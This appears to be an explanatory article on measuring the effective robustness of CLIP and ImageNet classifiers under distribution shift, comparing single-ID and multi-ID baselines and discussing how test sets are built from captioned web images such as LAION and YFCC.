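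Much of the ranking behind the negative value could be noise, because there were only 14 LAION models and their multi-ID values on ImageNet-V2 had a standard deviation of about half a point. Shi and colleagues recommend keeping the single-ID measure for models that share a training set and using the multi-ID measure as a supplement.

### Private or unclear training data

You can't build a matching ID test set without knowing what data a model was trained on. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the measure can't be properly applied to the CLIP models, which started the debate. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that outsiders must also trust OpenAI's analysis of how much the data overlaps with the test sets. The models trained on Instagram images and on Google's JFT collection have the same problem.

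A researcher could substitute a LAION test set for the missing one. This would probably remove part of the bias, since both collections come from the web. But if CLIP has an advantage on its own training distribution that doesn't show up on LAION images, the plane won't account for it. Any gain from that advantage on the OOD test set will then count as robustness.

Sometimes the data is public but the training distribution is still unclear. SLIP combines CLIP's training with a second method, SimCLR, which introduces different training images. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a CLIP model from before and after fine-tuning, so it's hard to say what distribution the averaged model "trained on". Shi and colleagues found that both had higher multi-ID effective robustness than the other models in some tests, but drew no firm conclusion because of this uncertainty.

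### Shifts without a straight trend

Fitting a plane makes sense only if OOD accuracy follows a straight line on the logit scale within each training source. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because its trend bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. Above it, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

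If you fitted one straight line through such a bend, models near the bend would fall below the line and those at both ends would be above it. A group of models could then look fragile just because its accuracies were close to the ResNet-50's. The theory of Miller and colleagues explains why this test set is unusual. They derive a nearly straight trend by assuming that the shift is independent of the models being tested, so the trend can break down when someone chooses the shift with knowledge of those models.

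The trend can also depend on details of the shift that seem minor. Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and got an R² of only 0.44 between accuracy on the clean and noisy images. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Another cause of curved trends is spurious correlation, where a feature such as the background predicts the class in the training data without being part of the object. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that on such datasets the relation between accuracies on different subpopulations stays curved even on the probit scale, which straightens it on datasets without spurious correlations. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the trend can even slope downwards, with better ID performance sometimes accompanying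 worse OOD performance. A baseline fitted to such models would predict lower OOD accuracy for models with higher ID accuracy, which is not what people usually mean by controlling for accuracy.

Shi and colleagues suggest using the measure only when the fit is good enough, but they don't name a threshold. Checking the trend within each training source as well as in the pool would be better. A pooled fit can be poor because the trend is curved or because one group really is more robust, and a threshold on the pooled fit would exclude both cases.

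### Too little spread in ID accuracy

The slopes are also hard to estimate if the models all have nearly the same ID accuracy. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, encountered an extreme case. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of 15 pretrained image encoders to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training and ID test images came from one dataset, and the OOD test images came from three others, with different laboratories and scanners.

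Sharma and Tapadiva scored the encoders by macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. In distribution, every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the dataset with the largest shift, scores ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. Because the ID scores vary so little, the baseline predicts nearly the same OOD score for every model, and subtracting it hardly changes their order. They concluded that effective robustness was uninformative here because it only repeated the OOD ranking, so they compared the rankings on the different datasets instead.

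The logit scale would not solve this, because it stretches the sampling noise near 1 as well as the differences between scores. The ID test set had roughly 3,100 images, so if the scores were plain accuracies, the difference between 0.994 and 0.997 would be about nine images. Training on smaller subsets, as Shi and colleagues did, is a more promising way to spread out the scores. A harder ID test set would also help.

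The hematology study also had a problem with its ID and OOD labels. DinoBloom, a family of encoders made for blood cells, had been trained on all three "OOD" datasets but not on the "ID" one, so the labels were reversed for these encoders, although they were correct for the simple classifiers built on them.

For multi-ID effective robustness, the two ID accuracies also have to vary separately. If their correlation on the logit scale is 0.99, the standard errors of the slopes are about seven times as large as with no correlation. This could easily happen when comparing two web collections with similar content, because even the mixture models would lie close to a single line. Predictions for models near that line would be affected little, since different combinations of slopes give almost the same results there, but predictions for a model far from it, such as one trained on a third source,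 could be badly wrong.

### Three or more training distributions

The formula extends easily. With k training distributions, the baseline adds up k logits, each with its own slope:

β(x_1, …, x_k) = expit(w_1 · logit(x_1) + … + w_k · logit(x_k) + b)

Most of the compute goes to training enough models to estimate the slopes. The number of dataset pairs grows from 3 with three datasets to 10 with five. If each pair needed as many mixtures as ImageNet and YFCC did, comparing five datasets would take 540 models trained on mixtures, in addition to those trained on single datasets. Fewer might be enough if the mixtures were chosen carefully, but Shi and colleagues compared only two datasets at a time and left reducing the compute to future work.

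Each added dataset also needs its own labelled test set, and the comparison can only use classes found in all the test sets. The YFCC test set covers 451 ImageNet classes and the LAION test set covers 408, so a comparison that includes both has at most 408 classes, and fewer if the OOD test set lacks any of them.

Running several two-way comparisons takes less work, but values of ρ from different comparisons can't be compared directly. Each comparison has its own plane and its own pool of models, so the same ImageNet model can have one ρ in the YFCC comparison and another in the LAION comparison. Comparing a YFCC model's ρ from the first with a LAION model's ρ from the second would therefore not show which model is more robust.

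## Building an in-distribution test set from captioned web images

YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so building a test set from either means deciding which class each image belongs to. Shi and colleagues did this automatically:

1. For YFCC, they searched each image's Flickr tags for ImageNet class names. LAION has no tags, so they searched the whole caption.
2. They labelled an image only if its text matched exactly one class.
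3. For every class with at least 100 labelled images, they held out 50 as test images and kept these out of the training data.

This gave them 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. They acknowledge that human labelling could produce a better test set.

The LAION test set covers so few classes partly because it comes from a random sample of 15 million pairs. The unused pairs in LAION-400M could supply test images for rarer classes.

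### Which images end up in the test set

A CLIP model trains on all the image-text pairs, but the test set can only include images whose text names exactly one class. Fang and colleagues applied a similar rule to the titles and descriptions in YFCC-15M, and 11.4% of the images passed. The caption "coffee mug next to my laptop" names two ImageNet classes, so the rule excludes that photo. Scenes with several objects are therefore probably rarer in the test set than in YFCC.

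The rule also misses images whose text doesn't name the object. Fang and colleagues found the class name in the tags of 74% of the ImageNet images whose Flickr text they had recovered, so a search of the tags would miss about a quarter of those images.

The test set is also balanced across classes, unlike images on the web. In Fang and colleagues' YFCC labels, the rarest class had one image and the most common had 280,351. On LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt's test set of LAION images, ImageNet models were 5 to 10 points less accurate when classes were weighted by their frequency in LAIONet than when they were weighted equally, partly because the models did worse on common classes. Accuracy on a balanced set is therefore not the accuracy to expect on random LAION images of these classes. But ImageNet's test set also has 50 images per class, so balancing makes the two ID accuracies easier to compare.

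### How a caption match goes wrong

"Puma" is a synonym for ImageNet's class "cougar", but Shirali and Hardt point out that on the web it commonly refers to a brand. Suppose a photo of shoes has the caption "Puma trainers, size 9". If the list of class names includes synonyms, the caption matches only "cougar", so the photo gets that label. A classifier that correctly predicts "running shoe", another ImageNet class, is then marked wrong.

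Requiring a unique match doesn't prevent this. It can catch a word like "crane", which names two ImageNet classes (a bird and a machine), but it misses the ambiguity with the shoe brand because the brand isn't an ImageNet class.

To find out how common such errors are, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, matched Flickr text to 100 ImageNet classes for images that already had human labels. When the tags matched exactly one class, that class was correct for about 92% of ImageNet images but only 51–58% of images from OpenImages, another labelled collection. They suspect this is because only ImageNet's images had been preselected for its classes before labelling. YFCC's images were not preselected for those classes either, so its error rate could be closer to that of OpenImages.

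LAION has no human labels for checking the matches, so Feuer and colleagues compared the matches with labels from a CLIP model. The two agreed 60% of the time. CLIP makes mistakes too (it mislabeled about 10% of the ImageNet images), so this doesn't mean that 40% of the matches are wrong.

Some classes are much noisier than others. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, searched Flickr for class names and checked the results by hand. The class actually appeared in 96% of the images for "lion", 41% for "hen", 38% for "parking meter" and 27% for "feather boa". For "cricket" the figure was 67%, even after they excluded results that mentioned words such as "batting" and "team". *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reported even noisier results from keyword searches for 100 ImageNet classes, with 10%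 to 50% of the labels correct.

### LAIONet

Shirali and Hardt used a stricter version of caption matching to recreate ImageNet from LAION-400M. About 21 million captions contained a class name or synonym. To check that the word had the intended meaning, they used CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with the class's name and dictionary definition, and kept captions with a similarity of at least 0.82. For "puma", captions with low similarity mostly belonged to pictures of the brand, and pictures of the animal became more likely as similarity increased.

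LAIONet excludes images that matched several classes and images in which the class name appeared as written text, since the caption might refer to the writing. It contains the 822,000 remaining images.

Raising the threshold improves label quality but shrinks the test set. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) used variants of LAIONet with lower thresholds, which had 1.93 million images at 0.75 and 3.26 million at 0.7. A threshold above 0.82 would have sharply reduced the number of classes.

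*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion* (2026) also builds a test set this way, called reLAIONet, with 25,251 images in 757 classes. It discards any caption containing a name that belongs to more than one class, and keeps at most 70 images per class, ranked by CLIP similarity to the class's name and definition.

To explain why ImageNet models did worse on LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP's image encoder to measure how similar the images within each class were to one another. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and the models recognised fewer of the images in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

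### Selection by caption and selection by image

Shirali and Hardt use a causal model to show how selection could produce this difference in variety. In the model, a class Y produces an image X and a text T, and someone then decides whether to include the pair (S = 1). For LAIONet, this decision depends only on the text, so

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

Among images with a given caption, the selected ones are therefore no more typical than the rest. A caption also contains much less information than an image, which limits how much selecting by caption can distort the mix of images in a class. The equation doesn't hold for ImageNet, because its annotators saw the images. If they tended to accept a hen standing in a farmyard and reject one half hidden behind a fence, ImageNet's hens would look more alike than hens in general.

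Three experiments support this account:

- ImageNet-V2 has three versions, in which an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of crowd workers agreed that an image showed its class. The version with the least agreement had more varied images than the one with the most, and was closer to LAIONet.
- Some of the recovered Flickr texts for ImageNet images fit many other classes better than the image's own class, so the text alone can't explain why these images were chosen.
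- When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions most similar to those texts, the images they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

The last two experiments are weaker evidence, because the recovered text may be incomplete and LAION often had no close match for it.

LAION's selection also depends on the images, because its creators used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text were too dissimilar. This is not a problem for an ID test set, because the LAION models' training data went through the same filter.

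### What "in-distribution" means for a constructed test set

Even within one source, the selection rule affects how accurate a model appears. Shirali and Hardt built several versions of LAIONet from the same 400 million pairs:

| Selection rule | Images | Classes | Accuracy drop for ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the definition, measured with CLIP | 822,000 | 915 | 5–12 points |
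| Similarity to the definition, measured with MPNet | 831,000 | 938 | 10–15 points |
| The 50 most similar captions in each class (CLIP) | 39,000 | 915 | 7–10 points (for models that do well on ImageNet) |

A reported "LAION accuracy" is therefore incomplete without the rule used to choose the test images. Shi and colleagues' rule is looser than any of these because it doesn't check what the matched word means.

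Human labelling wouldn't necessarily make a better ID test set. If annotators threw out every doubtful image, the labels would be cleaner, but the images would become more stereotypical and more like ImageNet's. The test set would then understate the advantage that web-trained models have on their own kind of data, which the second ID test set is meant to measure. Annotators could avoid much of this problem by correcting wrong labels and discarding only images that show none of the classes.

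### Which errors tilt the plane

The plane fitted to the two ID accuracies can absorb some errors in the test sets but not others.

Sampling error in accuracy on the web test set is small. With 22,550 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. This rises to at least 0.7 points in a comparison on ObjectNet, which can use at most 113 classes. Random error in the web accuracy also pulls its slope towards zero, which would move the plane closer to the single-ID baseline that favours web-trained models. But if two equally large groups differ by 0.8 on the logit scale, as in the earlier worked example, an error of 0.7 points shrinks the slope by less than 1%.

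Wrong labels lower every model's score if no model predicts them. If 10% of the labels are wrong in this way, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 45%, and one with 90% scores 81%. On the logit scale, these are drops of 0.20 and 0.75. The plane's slope and intercept can account for most of this effect, but not for its curvature at high accuracies. That curvature could look like a difference in robustness if one group of models were much more accurate than the other.

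The YFCC labels may be noisier than the LAION labels. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) searched for concepts separately in images and their captions, and found that the two were misaligned in 36.5% of YFCC-15M pairs and 5.3% of LAION-400M pairs. This is only indirect evidence about the test sets, because the YFCC labels come from tags.

Errors that one group of models can reproduce are more serious. A LAION model may have been trained on many images of shoes captioned "Puma", so if "puma" is among the class names it uses, it may predict "cougar" for a picture of shoes and be marked correct. An ImageNet model has been trained only on images of the animal under that label. Some classes also have a broader meaning in captions than in ImageNet. ImageNet's class "brass" means a memorial plaque, but LAIONet's images for it show other brass objects, which an ImageNet model was not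 trained to label "brass".

In both cases, web-trained models gain accuracy on the web test set that doesn't help them on OOD test sets, which use ImageNet's meanings. If this raises a web-trained model's score from 70% to 72% and the slope is 0.5, the plane's prediction for a model near 50% OOD accuracy rises by about 1.2 points, so the model's effective robustness falls by the same amount. Shirali and Hardt found that very few classes in LAIONet had large problems of this kind, but they had filtered captions by meaning, which Shi and colleagues did not.

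Labelling the images with CLIP instead would probably introduce a worse bias. In 2022 experiments by Feuer and colleagues, labels from CLIP and from caption matching were about equally accurate on ImageNet images (90% and 89%). They describe the matching errors as close to random noise, while CLIP's errors seemed to follow a pattern. The CLIP models under test could make the same errors, which would inflate their scores. *SELECT* (2024) similarly finds that when researchers use such a model's embeddings to search for images, label errors are more likely in fine-grained classes that the model handles badly.

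The plane's average error on ImageNet-V2 is only about half a point, which suggests that the constructed labels are good enough for prediction. The plane could still be tilted, because its slopes may absorb an error that affects a whole group of models, just as they can absorb a real robustness gain. A more direct test would be to correct the labels on a sample of the images by hand and see whether the gap between ImageNet models and web-trained models changes.

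## What the measure shows for ImageNet, YFCC and LAION models

Models trained on different data had nearly the same effective robustness on average once Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on two ID test sets. They compared ImageNet models separately with CIFAR-10, YFCC and LAION models. For each comparison, they fitted a single-ID line and a multi-ID plane to the same pool of models.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models

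The CIFAR-10 comparison had 148 models: 21 trained on CIFAR-10, 89 on ImageNet and 38 on mixtures of the two. None of them learned from web captions, so this comparison also tests whether the bias is peculiar to CLIP. The single-ID line used CIFAR-10 accuracy, which should favour the ImageNet models. The three OOD test sets have the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. These are the average values of effective robustness, in percentage points:

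| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 models, single-ID | CIFAR-10 models, multi-ID | ImageNet models, single-ID | ImageNet models, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | −1.68 | −1.43 | +1.05 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | −0.76 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.96 | −0.08 | +2.77 | −0.52 |
| Average | −1.43 | −0.76 | +2.58 | +0.04 |

The ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 2.58 points to 0.04. The gap between the two groups shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8, which is more informative than the average because the whole pool of models determines the baseline.

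The correction worked less well on CIFAR-10.1, where more than half of the gap remained (1.5 of 2.7 points). CIFAR-10 accuracy alone predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy with an average error of 1.07 points, and adding ImageNet accuracy reduced this error only to 0.93. On CIFAR-10.2, the average error fell much more, from 2.22 points to 0.95.

### ImageNet models and web-trained models

The YFCC comparison had 36 ImageNet models, 13 YFCC models and 54 models trained on mixtures. The LAION comparison had 37, 14 and 56. Here the single-ID line used ImageNet accuracy, as Fang and colleagues did for YFCC and *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) did for LAION. The table again shows average effective robustness in percentage points, with "web models" meaning the YFCC models in the upper half and the LAION models in the lower half:

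| Comparison | OOD test set | ImageNet models, single-ID | ImageNet models, multi-ID | Web models, single-ID | Web models, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | −1.23 | −0.19 | +1.69 | −0.16 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | −2.80 | −0.41 | +3.44 | +1.07 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | −1.25 | +0.14 | +1.90 | +0.89 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | −0.99 | +0.74 | +3.32 | +1.27 |
| YFCC | Average | −1.57 | +0.07 | +2.59 | +0.77 |
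| LAION | ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 | +0.05 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | −1.90 | +1.14 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| LAION | Average | −5.05 | −0.02 | +5.96 | 0.00 |

In the single-ID columns, both kinds of web-trained model look more robust than the ImageNet models on every test set, as in the earlier findings. With the plane, the average gap between LAION and ImageNet models fell from 11.0 points to almost exactly 0, and the gap between YFCC and ImageNet models fell from 4.2 points to 0.7.

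The YFCC models kept a lead of about 1.5 points on ImageNet-R. If the models were independent of one another, this lead would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. But the models share training images, and this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the plane. The YFCC models no longer have a lead on ImageNet-V2, the test set that first prompted the question.

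Effective robustness also varies between individual models, which the averages don't show. Adding the second ID test set reduced the standard deviation from 8.8 points to 1.1 for the LAION models on ImageNet-R, but only from 4.5 to 4.2 for the ImageNet models on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, the second test set accounts for most of the differences between training sources but hardly any of the differences among the ImageNet models. An individual ImageNet model can still be several points above or below the plane.

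### Where the second test set matters most

For each comparison, this table gives the fit of the line and the plane over the whole pool, with mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| OOD test set | Comparison | Single-ID error | Single-ID R² | Multi-ID error | Multi-ID R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | YFCC | 1.44 | 0.990 | 0.54 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-V2 | LAION | 1.33 | 0.992 | 0.51 | 0.999 |
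| ImageNet-R | YFCC | 2.55 | 0.879 | 1.30 | 0.965 |
| ImageNet-R | LAION | 9.23 | 0.216 | 1.32 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | YFCC | 1.56 | 0.928 | 1.31 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION | 7.90 | 0.281 | 2.10 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | YFCC | 2.60 | 0.903 | 1.98 | 0.936 |
| ObjectNet | LAION | 2.88 | 0.849 | 2.38 | 0.906 |

The biggest change is for LAION on ImageNet-R, where R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a model in this pool recognises renditions. The single-ID line fits neither group well because it runs between them, on average about 9 points above the ImageNet models and 9 points below the LAION models. The pattern on ImageNet-Sketch is nearly the same.

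A likely reason is that LAION contains many more renditions than ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that renditions make up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION-400M and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

On ImageNet-V2, a single test set already gave an R² of 0.99, so adding the second could raise it very little. The plane still cut the average error by more than half, which removed the gap between the groups. On ObjectNet, the plane helped least in the LAION comparison, leaving an average error of 2.4 points. A one-point gap between groups is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference there than on ImageNet-V2.

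### OpenCLIP models left out of the fit

Models that had no part in the fit provide a harder test. Shi and colleagues downloaded some of these models and made others by fine-tuning their own CLIP models on ImageNet. The last four columns of this table give multi-ID effective robustness on each OOD test set:

| Models | Web data | Single-ID average | Multi-ID average | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
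|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 | −0.33 | +3.12 | +2.49 | −0.22 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 | +0.38 | +7.49 | −1.31 | −1.35 |
| CLIP, from the SLIP project | YFCC | +5.35 | −1.34 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −4.16 | +1.49 |
| SLIP | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 | −0.12 | +5.75 | +2.11 | +5.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | +0.77 | −1.82 | +3.16 | −3.11 |
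| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.29 | +2.01 | +0.51 | +2.27 | +7.50 | −2.26 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.30 | +1.63 | +1.05 | +1.76 | +4.41 | −0.68 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.29 | +4.68 | +0.81 | +7.40 | +10.21 | +0.31 |

The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M are the strongest evidence for the plane. Their training set was about 27 times larger than that of any LAION model in the fit, and they were vision transformers, while the CLIP models in the fit were ResNets. Predictions from ImageNet accuracy alone were 39.8 points too low on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane predicted their accuracy to within 1.4 points on three of the four test sets.

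ImageNet-R is the exception, where a surplus of 7.49 points remained. The average of 1.30 makes the fit look better than it is, because small negative values on two other test sets cancel part of this surplus.

The surplus might be real robustness, or the plane might be slightly wrong this far from the models used to fit it. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that a model of this type (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M scores 62.9% on ImageNet and 73.4% on ImageNet-R. Near 73%, a surplus of 7.5 points is about 0.36 on the logit scale. If a typical model in the fit had 20% accuracy on an ID test set and the downloaded model had 63%, they would be 1.9 apart on the logit scale, and an error of about 0.19 in one slope could produce the whole surplus. Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the slopes, so it's hard to say how likely such an error is.

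The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION are probably near-identical versions of one network, since their values have a standard deviation below 0.25 points on every test set. They show that the plane can extrapolate to one much larger training run, but not that it does so reliably.

The plane had a smaller average error than the line in 27 of the 32 combinations of model group and test set. It had a larger error in four, three of them on ImageNet-Sketch. For the ordinary CLIP models from the SLIP project, the average error on ImageNet-Sketch was 1.49 points with the line and 4.16 with the plane.

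### SLIP and weight averaging

*SLIP* (2021) adds SimCLR to CLIP's training, so the model also learns to match differently altered copies of the same image. SLIP models trained on YFCC kept an average surplus of 3.19 points. The surplus was 5.02 on ObjectNet and 5.75 on ImageNet-R, although the ImageNet-R values varied a lot between models.

The ordinary CLIP models from the same project are a useful comparison for SLIP because they were also trained on YFCC. SLIP's average lead over them in effective robustness was 5.2 points with the line and 4.5 with the plane. Switching to the plane lowered both groups' effective robustness by similar amounts, as one would expect if it mainly removes the advantage of training on YFCC. SLIP's gain is therefore more likely to be real than zero-shot CLIP's.

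WiSE-FT is a way to fine-tune a zero-shot model without losing as much of its accuracy under distribution shift. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) gives the formula for averaging the original weights, θ₀, with the fine-tuned ones, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5, which gives both models equal influence. The averaged LAION models still had a surplus of 4.68 points, nearly all of it from renditions. The surplus was 10.21 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.40 on ImageNet-R, but less than 1 point on each of the other two test sets.

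The results for ordinary fine-tuning hint at the source of this surplus. On ImageNet-Sketch, the fine-tuned LAION models were 3.5 points above the line but 7.5 points above the plane, so adding the second test set made them look more robust. Fine-tuning probably raised their ImageNet accuracy relative to their LAION accuracy. The plane would then predict sketch accuracy closer to that of ImageNet models, which do poorly on sketches, even though the fine-tuned models had already learned from LAION's drawings. The same mismatch may also raise the measured robustness of WiSE-FT models.

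Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP or WiSE-FT because the gains were not consistently significant across test sets and the training distributions are unclear. If neither ID test set matches a model's training distribution, the plane may predict too low an accuracy, for the same reason the single-ID line did for CLIP.

### Rankings among models with the same training data

The plane also changes the order of models within a group. This table gives Kendall's τ between the multi-ID ranking and the single-ID ranking, which uses the group's own test set as the reference:

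| Comparison | Models ranked | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNet models | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YFCC | YFCC models | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| LAION | ImageNet models | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LAION | LAION models | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, τ was between 0.67 and 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 models but only 0.15 to 0.49 for the ImageNet models.

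Kendall's τ compares how two measures order each pair of models. The 14 LAION models form 91 pairs, and a τ of −0.49 means the two measures put 23 pairs in the same order and 68 in opposite orders. For the 13 YFCC models on ImageNet-V2, 40 pairs were in the same order and 38 in opposite orders, which is about what two unrelated rankings would give.

A small error in the slopes is a plausible cause of the negative values. If the single-ID line is a little too steep for the LAION models and the plane isn't quite steep enough, stronger models would rank low on one measure and high on the other, even if all 14 were equally robust. Random error in OOD accuracy is an unlikely cause, because a model that does better on ImageNet-V2 by luck gets higher effective robustness on both measures, which makes the rankings agree more.

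When models share a training set, adding a second ID test set can introduce such errors without removing any bias, which supports keeping the single-ID measure for these models. For example, the multi-ID ranking of the YFCC models on ImageNet-V2 would be a poor basis for choosing an architecture.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard image classifiers. Their evidence supports this well for models like the ones they trained, which were ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 CLIP models trained on at most 15 million YFCC or LAION pairs. The large single-ID gaps nearly vanish for both sources, and the result is especially clear on ImageNet-V2. A value near zero does not by itself show whether the web data taught these models anything useful about the shift.

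There is less evidence for larger models. It comes mainly from the OpenCLIP results, which agree with the conclusion on three test sets but not on ImageNet-R, where the 7.49-point surplus remains. The averages also depend on the choice of test sets. Two of the four contain renditions, so drawings and similar images count for half of every average, while only ObjectNet was built around unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

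OpenAI's CLIP models remain untested because their training data is private, and the LAION results may not apply to them. *LAION-5B* compares OpenAI's models with LAION-trained models of the same network size. With the larger ViT-L/14 network, OpenAI's model is 2.8 points better than the LAION-400M model on ImageNet but 9.1 points better on ObjectNet. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the two are within half a point on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, yet the LAION model is 7.1 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. Models trained on different web collections can therefore differ a lot under a particular shift, even if their ImageNet accuracies are close.

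*Interpreting CLIP* cites the finding that no group of models is significantly more robust once YFCC accuracy is included, but it uses ImageNet as the only reference in its own study of 16 CLIP image encoders. The encoders' training sets include LAION-2B and DataComp, another large web collection. Using ImageNet alone is reasonable for studying which models keep their ImageNet accuracy on related test sets, but it doesn't show whether the multi-ID result holds for those larger datasets.

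In *LCA-on-the-Line*, a separate team (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) recognised the same problem with comparing ImageNet models and vision-language models. They objected that the multi-ID method needs several evaluation runs, and they proposed a different measure instead of testing that method's plane on their own 75 models.

### Tests at larger scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the multi-ID comparison with models trained on billions of image-text pairs. Recent work mostly measures robustness by accuracy on the shifted test sets or against a single-ID baseline. *AspectCLIP* (2026), for example, treats higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as evidence that a new training method makes CLIP more robust.

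Differences in training data make such comparisons harder to interpret. *CLIMP* (2026) introduces CLIP-style models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. These models, trained on about 12 million captioned images from CC12M, were more accurate on ImageNet-O, another ImageNet variant, than a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which is 167 times larger. *CLIMP* presents this as direct evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data for OOD robustness. But the training data also came from different sources, and the comparison doesn't control for accuracy on data from either source.

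*VLM Robustness* (2025), a set of research notes, covers over 60 visual encoders and over 60 generative vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. On average, the generative models lost less accuracy under shift than the encoders. Rewording the prompts or lowering the image resolution moved the generative models along their line but not off it. The notes use ImageNet as the reference for every model, so part of the generative models' advantage could come from the bias that the plane is meant to remove.

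Some of the models needed for a larger test already exist. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained CLIP models and a variant called MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They used three open collections of 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION, an updated version of LAION-2B. On two of these, they trained small to very large networks, using from 1.28 million to about 3 billion samples. This range should give the wide spread of accuracies needed to fit a plane. They released the models, including intermediate versions, and tested them on ImageNet and its shifted variants.

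Nezhurina and colleagues compare models by predicting error from the amount of computation used in training, and don't control for accuracy on each training source. Fitting a plane would require a labelled test set for each collection, made of images the models had not seen in training. Those images are easier to set aside before training than after. It would also require training models on mixtures of the collections, because Nezhurina and colleagues trained each model on only one.

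## Comparing pretraining sources and filters

Researchers also use effective robustness to compare training data. Two studies from 2022 did this with ImageNet accuracy as the only reference. Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training images. *Quality Not Quantity* compared six web sources and found that no source produced the most robust models on every shift. Only some of these conclusions hold regardless of the reference test set.

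### Five possible causes of CLIP's lead

Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes: the size of CLIP's training set, the images in it, learning from captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image to its own caption and not to others. The subsampling results had already ruled out size.

Testing the effect of captions required images with both class labels and their original text. No suitable dataset existed, so researchers built ImageNet-Captions. They started with ImageNet's 2011 release, which lists a web address for each of its 14.2 million images. They kept the 642,147 images that came from Flickr and belonged to the 1,000 competition classes. They then removed images that weren't in the 2012 training set, along with any text containing profanity. For the remaining 463,622 images, they collected the title, description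 and tags from Flickr. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

A CLIP model trained on these captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same images reached 48.7%. With captions that contained only a template and the class name, CLIP reached 50.5%. The text had a large effect on accuracy, but all these models stayed near the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted test sets. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million captions, also raised accuracy without raising effective robustness.

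Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments on prompts, varying the templates and class names. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. For example, the best-known CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, which is 5.7 points above Recht and colleagues' line. If it guessed at random on half the images, its scores would fall to about 38% and 35%. At that ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts 22% on ImageNet-V2, so the model's effective robustness would rise to 13 points.

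One test of the contrastive loss used methods such as SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn from images alone. When trained on ImageNet, these methods gave little or no effective robustness.

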